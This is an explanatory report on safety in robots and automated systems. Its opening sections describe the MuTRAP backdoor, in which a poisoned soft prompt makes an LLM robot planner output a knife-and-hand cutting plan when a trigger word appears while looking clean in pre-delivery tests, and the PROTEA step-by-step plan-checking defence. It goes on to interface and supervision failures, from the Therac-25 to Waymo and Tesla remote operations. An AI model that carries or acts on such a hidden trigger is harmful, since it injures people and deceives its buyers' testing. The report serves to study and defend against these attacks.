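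In *MuTRAP*, the attacker either supplies the training examples for the soft prompt or carries out the training, without altering the central model or the robot's hardware. The planner then works normally until an instruction contains one of the trigger words, at which point it writes a harmful plan. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Gadget in *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

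The team tested seven language models on household tasks from VirtualHome, a simulated home, with two triggers for each model. Attack rates ran from 97.3% to 100%. The score gives equal credit for each of three steps: finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand. A plan that stops after the second step therefore earns two thirds of the credit even though it injures no one. The effect is small even in the worst case. If every missing step in the 97.3% result was the cut itself, 3 × 2.7 = 8.1% of the plans lacked it and about 92% contained it.

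Testing before delivery would probably miss the backdoor. Without a trigger, between 99.4% and 100% of the planners' output was free of the harmful steps. Across six ordinary tasks in the simulator, the average success of all five models tested was slightly higher after the attack than before. Results on individual tasks varied much more, and one model's success at petting the cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%. A buyer might notice that drop by comparing the model with a clean copy, but few buyers would have one.

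A backdoor can also be triggered by accident. With ten triggers chosen by older methods, the planner produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time when another word replaced the trigger. The *MuTRAP* method reduced this to 2.5%. Even at the lower rate, an operator could unintentionally set off the attack by using an unusual word, and an investigator might mistake the cause of any resulting injury for a malfunction.

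The researchers also tested the attack on a physical robot, a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base with a camera overhead. They put toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table, then asked the robot to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the request. The robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and made the cutting motion on the hand. The project's web page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, shows one harmful run and one normal run on the real robot. The paper doesn't report how many physical trials there were, so the rates near 100% apply only to written plans. The trigger in the paper is an invented word, but Gadget describes a two-letter one, so the team may have filmed more than one version.

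The attack requires a poisoned soft prompt, and then someone has to get the trigger into an instruction. Patel (2026) points out in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the demonstration does not show that adding two letters makes an ordinary robot dangerous. Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no proprietary models and no industrial or medical tasks. Their largest models have about eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

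### Checking the plan for harm

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which a second language model, which the owner has to trust, checks the robot's plan one step at a time. The system first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. After each approved step, it updates a record of where everything is, and it halts the robot if the next step looks harmful. The record is meant to help detect harm that no single step reveals. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmful if the robot put someone's medicine in it three steps earlier.

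To test this, the team inserted 91 harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome, some in consecutive steps and others scattered among harmless steps. The table compares the step-by-step method with showing the judge the whole plan at once.

| Language model acting as judge | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: step by step | Alarms that were correct: whole plan | Alarms that were correct: step by step |
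|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three judges, the step-by-step version caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler method but raised many more false alarms, for instance when a robot merely approached a bin or threw out clean towels. But it helped three other models, which had caught between 51% and 79% of harmful plans when they saw the whole plan.

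Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both papers, called the defence "reasonably accurate" in Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. That is fair for the test set, but harmful plans would be far rarer in a real kitchen. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that catches it but also stops 5% of the harmless plans would give the owner about 50 false alarms for each real one.

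PROTEA's results also don't show how well it would stop the *MuTRAP* attack. The harmful behaviours in PROTEA fall into six groups, none of which involves cutting a person: fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, loss of important items, and poisoning. Altaweel and colleagues did use a real arm, but they used it to show that a harmful plan could be carried out. The arm threw a container of medicine in the bin.

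### Right in words, unsafe on a wet floor

PROTEA's judge works from a description in words, which may leave out what makes a movement dangerous. Ma, Guo and colleagues build their argument on this gap in their February 2026 survey, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*. They write that researchers tend to treat a robot either as a language model that someone can trick or as a conventional machine that someone can disrupt, but they believe many failures fit neither description. A plan in words leaves out force, friction and timing, which physical safety depends on. The same action can also be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, so an action approved before the robot moves may be dangerous once it is moving.

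Suppose the hospital robot receives the instruction "Take this to ward 6, and stop if anyone steps out." The order is sensible and the plan follows it exactly. The robot travels at v = 1.5 metres per second, its scanner reacts to anything within 70 centimetres, and the brakes engage after t = 0.2 seconds. Its stopping distance is vt + v²/2cg, where c is the friction between wheels and floor and g is the acceleration of gravity. On a dry floor, with c = 0.6, the robot needs 49 centimetres and stops in time. On a newly mopped floor, with c = 0.15, the robot following the same plan needs 107 centimetres and hits the person at about one metre per second.

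The example supports Ma and colleagues' point about checks that consider only words. It gives weaker support to their larger claim that such failures form a separate class. Makers of driverless trolleys had to allow for wet floors long before language models existed, and slowing down still works. At half the speed, this robot would stop within 34 centimetres even on the wet floor, whatever the plan. A language-based planner does make the problem harder by combining movements that no engineer has tested together. Ma and colleagues mention robots that used too much force or chose an unstable grip after misinterpreting phrases such as "move quickly".

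A language model's refusals do not reliably prevent harmful physical commands, since a robot may give a safe spoken answer and still carry out an unsafe action.

### From simulators and laboratory arms to products

In the VirtualHome simulator, cutting is a single command. A real arm has to find the knife, grip it and bring the blade to the right place, and it may fail at any of these steps. Before the attack, Al Nahian and colleagues' planners reached the goal in 37% to 69% of ordinary simulated tasks on average. Planners that often fail at ordinary tasks would presumably fail to carry out some harmful plans too, so an attack success rate near 100% for written plans does not measure the rate of injuries.

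Recent work on misleading images has a similar weakness. A survey by Li and colleagues lists 14 physical attacks on vision systems, published from 2018 to 2026, and the test material for each. The four that used real-world data all date from 2021 or earlier. For the five published since 2024, the survey lists a driving simulator or recorded images, though some may have had outdoor trials that it leaves out.

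Laboratory figures can also be too low. A researcher may try an attack on a few models and report the average, whereas an attacker can buy one product and practise on it until an attack works. If other robots of that type run the same model, the same attack may well work on them too.

Products often have protections that the laboratory set-up lacks, but these do not cover every case. The UR5e arm in the *MuTRAP* demonstration has Universal Robots' separate limits on speed and force. Such limits suit a blunt gripper, but a real knife can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded hand. This is why *ANNIE* requires robots holding dangerous tools to keep their distance from people. In the *MuTRAP* demonstration, the toy hand lay on the table beside the cutting board, and the researchers describe no sensor that would have kept the blade away from it.

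## How do poor operator interfaces cause accidents?

A machine can hurt someone even when its sensors work and nobody has attacked it, because its operator has misunderstood what it is doing. The operator interface often causes this misunderstanding. For example, the remote operator of the hospital delivery robot knows only what the screen shows and can act only through its buttons. The table gives five design flaws that could lead this operator to create a hazard.

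| Flaw in the interface | Example at the hospital desk | What the operator wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's real state is not visible | The camera picture froze a minute ago, but nothing marks it as old | The corridor is still empty |
| One control does different things in different modes | "Continue" means "keep waiting" when the robot is parked and "drive on" when it has paused in a corridor | Pressing the button will keep the robot where it is |
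| Control passes to another console without matching settings | A colleague's desk takes over the robot with its speed slider still at maximum | The robot will carry on at its present speed |
| A serious alarm looks and sounds like trivial ones | "Contact with a person" has the same chime as "drawer left open" | Nothing urgent has happened |
| The machine accepts a command with an unclear meaning | "Bring back the blue box", when there are two | The robot knows which box |

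Either of the first two flaws can cause mode confusion, in which the operator believes the device is in one mode when it is in another. The fourth leads to alarm overload, in which harmless alarms are so frequent that the operator stops treating any alarm as a warning.

Accidents usually involve several of these flaws, along with poor training, thin staffing or faulty software. Three well-documented accidents involved a radiation machine, a drone and a warship. None of these machines used a learned model, but people operated all three through computers.

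### The Therac-25 and "Malfunction 54"

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six people massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from public documents. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no authority officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software is incomplete.

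To make X-rays, the machine fired a powerful electron beam at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. To treat patients with the electrons directly, it used a beam about 100 times weaker and no target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place, and the hazard was that the machine could fire the full-strength beam with no target in its path.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She noticed and quickly changed it to "e". The software missed the correction because it had already begun setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. The beam was set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, but the screen showed an ordinary electron treatment.

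When the operator started the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", with only "dose input 2" as an explanation. The screen also showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 she had ordered, which suggested an underdose. Such pauses were routine, and a single keypress resumed the treatment. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor had no power and the intercom did not work. She pressed the key, and the patient, who was trying to get off the table after the first shot, received a second and died five months later.

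The first shot was mainly a software failure, and clearer messages would not have prevented it. The second was also an interface failure, because the display gave the operator a false reading, a meaningless code and an easy way to continue. She had been told in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. But the manufacturer had left out independent hardware protections that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had included. The Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware kept the error from injuring anyone.

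### The lever that cut off a drone's fuel

Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. They find that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a system state that the designers handled badly or overlooked. The crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 fits that description.

US Customs and Border Protection used the drone, which has a 66-foot (20-metre) wingspan, to patrol the Mexican border. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US accident investigation agency, each console had a lever whose function depended on whether that console was flying the aircraft or operating the camera. On the pilot's console, the forward position let fuel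 into the engine and the middle position shut it off. On the camera operator's console, the forward position opened the camera's iris and the middle position locked it. The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle.

That night the pilot's console froze, so he decided to fly the drone from the camera console. The procedure required him to match its levers to those on the frozen console before the transfer, but he did not. The drone therefore received a command to close the fuel valve as soon as the camera console took control.

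According to the log in the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the transfer took place at 03:32:57, and an engine-out warning appeared four seconds later on a lower screen, among several other highlighted warnings in no order of urgency. The main display on the camera console did not show engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need them. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped out. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why, and he concluded that the second console had frozen too.

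The crew then switched off the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-link procedure, in which it climbs to 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) and flies a set route until someone restores contact. The procedure required a working engine. Without one, the drone glided down until hills and the curve of the earth blocked the radio signal, and it crashed within 100 yards of a house. No one was hurt. The NTSB found that the second console had been working all along, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. He had little time to do so, because the ground station lost all data from the drone two minutes and six seconds after the transfer.

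The interface explains why the engine stopped and why nobody noticed, but the pilot only had to change consoles because his had locked up. A log recorded 16 earlier lockups in about four months, and the maintenance crew had dealt with the most recent of these by swapping circuit cards between the consoles. The pilot had also missed five parts of his training, including both lessons on handovers. Customs and Border Protection had allowed him to fly only if an instructor was in the ground station, but the instructor was in another building.

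A change proposed after the crash would block any transfer while the levers were in different positions. This would protect untrained pilots as well as trained ones. When the NTSB wrote its letter, it could not judge how well the change worked because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the design details it had requested.

### A destroyer that seemed to lose its steering

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The crew believed they had lost steering, but it had not failed.

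A few minutes earlier, the captain had noticed the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. Both stations used touchscreens. According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the system was in a mode called backup manual, in which any station could take control from another without the agreement of the operator there. At 05:20:39, the steering also moved to the lee helm, according to the NTSB report as quoted in the trade magazine Professional Mariner. Both sailors said they had been transferring only the throttles, and investigators could not establish which of them moved the steering.

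The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to offset the current. When his station lost control, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left. The two throttles, which a sailor can link to move together, were no longer linked. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, to 44 revolutions per minute, while the right one stayed at 87. This made the ship turn left faster.

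A red button on the bridge would have returned the steering to the helmsman, but nobody pressed it. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's summary of the official reports, describes how two people misunderstood it. The helmsman thought the button would send the steering to a station at the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped that step because she thought the ship was still in backup manual, the mode the button selects, when the transfer had actually put it into a computer-assisted mode. Her mistake was a textbook case of mode confusion. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button would probably have prevented the collision.

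The rudder swung 33 degrees to the left while the stern station briefly had control. By the time the bridge had turned the rudder to the right, less than a minute remained before the collision, which happened a little over three minutes after the steering changed stations.

The NTSB found that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely, according to PassageMaker, a boating magazine that reproduces the agency's findings. But the agency named the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures, as the probable cause. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and sailors could qualify for the job without showing that they could do it. Two people on the bridge were on loan from a ship with a different system. The bridge crew had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the captain had chosen to rearrange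 the controls in heavy traffic.

ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* describes a three-dimensional model of the two stations, on which it is easy to overlook which station is steering or whether the throttles are linked. The journalists doubt that any training could have been adequate, but the evidence doesn't show this, because this crew never had adequate training. Better displays alone might not have been enough. Soule notes that on a similar destroyer the propeller speeds were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge, yet no one noticed that the *McCain*'s throttles were mismatched for more than a minute before the collision.

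After surveying its crews, the Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). A sailor can feel when two levers are out of line, but physical levers did not prevent the drone crash at Nogales, which happened because one lever was still where the camera operator had left it. Both the ship and the drone allowed control to pass to a new station before anyone had confirmed what that station would do with it.

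### Was it the operator's fault?

Early news reports blamed the pilot for the Nogales crash. FlightGlobal attributed it to operator error, citing preliminary information from the NTSB. The NTSB's final statement of probable cause began with his failure to use the checklist. It also listed the instructor's absence, but not the double-purpose lever. The agency criticised the lever in its separate letter because the design could shut down the engine if a pilot failed to follow the procedure.

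The mistake was easy to make. The pilot only had to forget to move the lever, because its usual position on the camera console was the one that stopped the engine. He had 519 hours on an older drone, the Predator A, which had no such lever to match, and only 27 hours on the Predator B. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar drone had also shut down after a Coast Guard crew switched operating positions, though that crew restarted it. The two cases suggest that replacing the pilot would not have removed the hazard, but they do not give an error rate, because nobody has published how many transfers went well.

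The pilot was still partly responsible, because he skipped the checklist for changing consoles. It was in the ground station, and that part had only five short items. He told investigators that he was in a hurry, but the technician remembered him telephoning for help before he made the switch. The autopilot was holding the drone's height, speed and heading, so he could probably have spared a minute to read them. Whoever designed the consoles should also answer for the fact that skipping one item stopped the engine, and so should whoever let him fly without an instructor.

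### What carries over to machines with learned models

These lessons apply whether a person, ordinary software or a neural network chooses the machine's movements. A new console should not take control until its settings match those of the old one, and both operators should be able to see who controls what. Urgent alarms should have their own sound and appear at the top of the list. The display should show the machine's measured state as well as what the operator typed. The Therac-25's display showed the operator only the treatment mode that had been typed in, not the mode the machine was actually in.

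Clear mode labels help less when a learned model controls a device, because nobody can list the device's movements in advance. A label such as "delivering" on a hospital robot operator's screen doesn't show whether the robot will wait behind a parked bed or squeeze past it. The operator has to predict that, and people who supervise driverless vehicles have to make similar predictions in much less time.

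In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants saw different kinds of information about a robot and judged whether it would succeed at a task. The robots ran on foundation models, large models trained for many tasks at once. An estimate of the robot's success rate at the task was the most useful information. Participants also asked about the robot's strength, dexterity and senses, and eight wanted to know how fast it could do the task. A success rate helps someone decide whether to send the robot, but it is less useful for safety because a late delivery and a collision both count as failures.

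*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tested whether people predict a robot's single actions better after explaining its behaviour to themselves or seeing erroneous examples. Participants learned how a simulated robot behaved in each of two small worlds and then predicted its actions in layouts they had not seen. In one world, a taxi robot delivers a package across a four-by-three grid. It loses one point for every action and extra points for mud, and it earns a reward at recharge stations. It may therefore take a detour that looks like a mistake to anyone who does not know about the reward. The taxi has only six possible actions, and participants were taught how it behaves, whereas visitors in a hospital corridor get no lessons before they meet a robot.

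### When the control is a sentence

A spoken or written command is also a control, but it has no fixed positions. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the instructions robots receive as often incomplete. If a nurse asks for the blue box and there are two, the nurse will assume the robot knows which one to bring unless it asks.

Models are not good at noticing when they should ask for clarification. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimated how well they understood vague commands, and in many cases produced something drastically different from what the person wanted. A system that asked clarifying questions gave more consistent results, and a user study found these closer to what people intended. These were tests of visual results, and the work has not yet been extended to robots moving in real surroundings.

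*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) presents a robot system that responds to vague remarks such as "I'm thirsty" by looking for a cup or a drink. In simulated and real settings, the system planned the task successfully more than 80% of the time and carried out its movements with more than 95% accuracy, at ten updates a second. If a robot understands requests less reliably than it moves, smooth motion doesn't show that it has understood. A mistake that is only a nuisance when the robot fetches a drink could kill someone when it fetches medicine.

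A robot can deal with a gap in its instructions by filling it in or by asking. The *Anatomy* survey covers both approaches. The InSpire system has the model work out where the target is relative to the robot before it acts, while AskToAct learns to request the missing details. Filling in the gap is quicker, but the operator may never find out that the robot guessed.

Before a robot can ask for clarification, it has to detect that the instruction is missing something. *CLUE* (2026) uses the model's attention weights, numbers that link each word of the instruction to parts of the camera image. If "apple" links to two places, the instruction is probably ambiguous. A second neural network learns to recognise such patterns and marks the ambiguous parts of the image. An interface could use these marks to highlight both apples for the operator. *Take That for Me* (2025) covers instructions in which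 "that" refers to an object the robot cannot see. The robot tries to identify the object on its own and asks only if it fails.

When a robot asks a person to clarify an ambiguous instruction, a hard question may get a wrong or uncertain answer and lead to more questions. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, argue that earlier systems chose questions that would narrow down the options fastest, without enough regard for how easily a person could answer. Their system compares visible features of the candidate objects and looks for a question that is both informative and easy to answer, repeating this until one object remains.

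Wrong answers reduce the information a question supplies. Two yes-or-no questions that each halve the options are enough to identify one of four equally likely boxes, so each supplies one bit of information. If people answer wrongly with probability e, each question supplies only 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. With one wrong answer in ten, that is about 0.53 bits, roughly half as much.

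A robot that treats every answer as correct will still narrow the choice to one box after two questions. With the same 10% error rate per answer, that box will be the right one only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), but the robot will treat the choice as certain and the nurse will assume it is correct. For medicines, the robot could scan the barcode on the box and leave only if it matches the order.

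## Can a supervising human correct the machine in time?

Even with a clear display, a supervisor has to be watching, notice that something is wrong, work out what the machine is doing without mistaking which mode it is in, and act before anyone gets hurt. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at this job and why better automation can make it harder. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument doesn't depend on what kind of program is in control.

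Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator to watch the machine and do the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Skills also fade without practice. An operator who has let the machine do the work for months is close to a beginner when taking over, usually because something unusual has happened. Someone who steps in suddenly must also work out the current state of the process, which a person controlling it by hand would already roughly know. An automatic controller can make this harder by compensating for a growing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer compensate.

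Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She recommended alarms, regular periods of manual control and simulator sessions, but noted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

### A test driver with nothing to do

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 44 mph (71 km/h) when Elaine Herzberg walked across the road ahead, pushing a bicycle. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements and predicted her path afresh.

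The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second pause after such detections so that false ones would not cause violent braking. The alarm therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The employee had been looking down at her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and seldom checked the video from inside its cars. Uber kept the car maker's automatic emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

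A warning of 0.2 seconds was too short for anyone to act on. The design depended on a person watching an almost uneventful road for hours without any prompt, a task Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as beyond most people. The driver was still at fault for looking at a phone, but Uber had good reason to expect that one of its drivers would eventually stop watching the road.

### Seconds and metres

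Drivers do better when the car warns them early, but how quickly they take over varies widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 35 mph (56 km/h), a car would cover between about 30 and 400 metres in that time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device. These times also understate how long drivers need to be ready, because someone can grip the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

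A remote operator also receives the picture late. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* lists the delays they reported. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. The last column shows how far a vehicle travels at 35 mph during each delay.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
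| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | 1.6–2.2 metres, 7.8 at worst |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | 2.3 metres |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | 3.1 metres |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | 3.9 metres |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back | 4.7 metres, then 1.3 |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | 5.2 metres |

The senator's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 mph, a car moves about its own length in that time. A remote driver sees a delayed picture, and the command to brake then takes time to reach the car. With Motional's delays, a remote driver would brake 0.38 seconds later than the same person in the driver's seat, which adds about 6 metres to the stopping distance at that speed.

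In remote assistance, where the vehicle's own software does the braking, the delay matters much less. The senator's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how long a delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The human also takes longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says the average time between a question and its answer is "a matter of seconds".

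### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

Remote assistance, which the hospital robot also uses, avoids part of Bainbridge's problem because nobody has to keep watching an uneventful road. Waymo (2024), a driverless taxi company, describes the same arrangement for its cars, and Aurora has a similar one for its driverless lorries. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a lorry should remain safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the motorway.

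A human supervisor's answer to a machine can be more dangerous than no answer. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs that order other traffic to stop, were out. The following account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

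An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary traffic, and nobody was hurt.

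The NTSB published this account on 3 March 2026 as preliminary and subject to change. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the finding, because the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. In January the agency expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The preliminary account doesn't explain what the agent could see, how long the agent took to answer or why the software acted on the answer.

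The senator's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The licence concern applies mainly to Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. The car had already stopped for the bus before it sent the question, so a delay of 150 milliseconds can hardly explain the agent's answer, though a frozen or unclear picture might.

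### One "No" and its possible meanings

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that it wasn't a school bus, that its lights were off, or that the agent couldn't see any lights. The NTSB's account doesn't mention a button for "I can't tell". The prompt was also about the scene and didn't include what the car would do next. An agent might think harder about "May the car drive past this bus?" than about a question on lights. The vehicles driving past may also have made the bus look inactive, although that is a guess.

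The companies' main reassurance is that their software rejects bad advice. Waymo's reply to the senator gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This works when the car's sensors can detect the danger, but less well when the advice is factual information. Software that requests help because it is uncertain about the signals has little basis for rejecting the answer.

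The risk of an illegal pass depends heavily on how the software uses that answer. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars send 1,000 such questions, half of them about buses with active signals, and that agents answer 2% of them wrongly. If a single "No" is enough to release the car, 500 × 0.02 = 10 cars would pass a bus illegally. If a second agent must also answer "No" without seeing the first reply, and the two agents make mistakes independently, the expected number falls to 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2, or one for every 5,000 questions.

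The agents' mistakes may have a common cause, however. If a lorry hides the stop arms from the camera, both agents will receive the same misleading picture. If such pictures cause three of the ten wrong answers, the second agent will repeat those three errors, and about three cars will still pass.

If errors are independent and the error rate for inactive buses is again 2%, the stricter rule makes about 20 cars wait unnecessarily instead of 10, and agents have to give 500 extra answers. The extra waits and work seem acceptable because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" usually causes only a short wait. Waymo could avoid the extra staff time by keeping the car stationary as long as its sensors indicate flashing lights or a stop arm, whatever the agent answers. A false detection would then hold the car until the bus left.

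### Driving from a desk

Tesla's remote staff can drive the car as well as advise it. Tesla told the senator on 26 March 2026 that remote driving was a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Before handing over control, the software checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the vehicle. Tesla argues that remote driving moves a stranded car sooner than sending someone to collect it.

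Two Tesla robotaxis had already crashed in Austin while remote operators were driving them. In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. According to Electrek (2026), the remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries and did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car had passengers. The details became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

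Three more crashes under remote control have followed. In Houston in May 2026, a robotaxi got stuck in a residential dead end, and the remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a hidden tree stump at just over 3 km/h (2 mph), according to Infobae's *Nueva polémica para Tesla* (2026). UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes two from August. A car in Dallas touched a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and one in Austin touched a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. That makes five such crashes among Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports.

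The reports show that a remote operator who takes over a stationary car can drive it into something. In the first two crashes, the car hit the fence or the barricade even though a second person was already on board. The reports can't confirm Infobae's suggestion that accidents seem more likely whenever a remote operator steps in, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators drive. Operators also take over mainly when a car is stuck, and a person in the driver's seat might have hit the hidden stump too.

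Nobody has published evidence that video delay contributed. At 8 mph, a car travels more than four metres during a 0.3-second delay and a one-second reaction time, so a remote driver close to a fence has little room for error. The 10 mph limit keeps the consequences small, because a car at that speed has about a twelfth of the kinetic energy it would have at 35 mph. Like the restriction on the Jeep's steering, a speed limit enforced by the car itself could also limit what an intruder could do after hijacking the remote controls.

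Waymo has a much narrower tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained employee can make the car move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on staffing. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides more than 400,000 rides a week. That is 43 cars per agent, or about 34 rides for each hour an agent works. These figures don't show how many cars one person handles at once, because agents take requests one at a time from a shared pool and not every car is on the road all the time. Waymo treats the real ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene.

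About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. A US team handles the most complex cases, such as collisions. Agents must pass a test for each type of request, practise on recordings of real events and requalify every six months. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. Aurora's staff investigate the cause of the error and may change the software tool instead, which seems more useful if a badly worded question caused the mistake.

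Working conditions vary too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's usually spend 7.5 hours a day at their desks. Waymo measures its agents by "correctness and handling time". These can conflict, because studying an unclear picture for longer makes an agent more likely to be right but slower to answer.

TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's own best practice. The audit included several days at one of the centres. It took place before the wrong answer in Austin, and Waymo has published no error rate from it.

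The companies have one strong argument for these arrangements. A car can ask for help instead of guessing or blocking the road, and nobody has to steer it over a video link. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the staff to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. But a pilot in cloud relies on the controller for facts the pilot can't check from the cockpit, and a controller's mistake can contribute to a crash.

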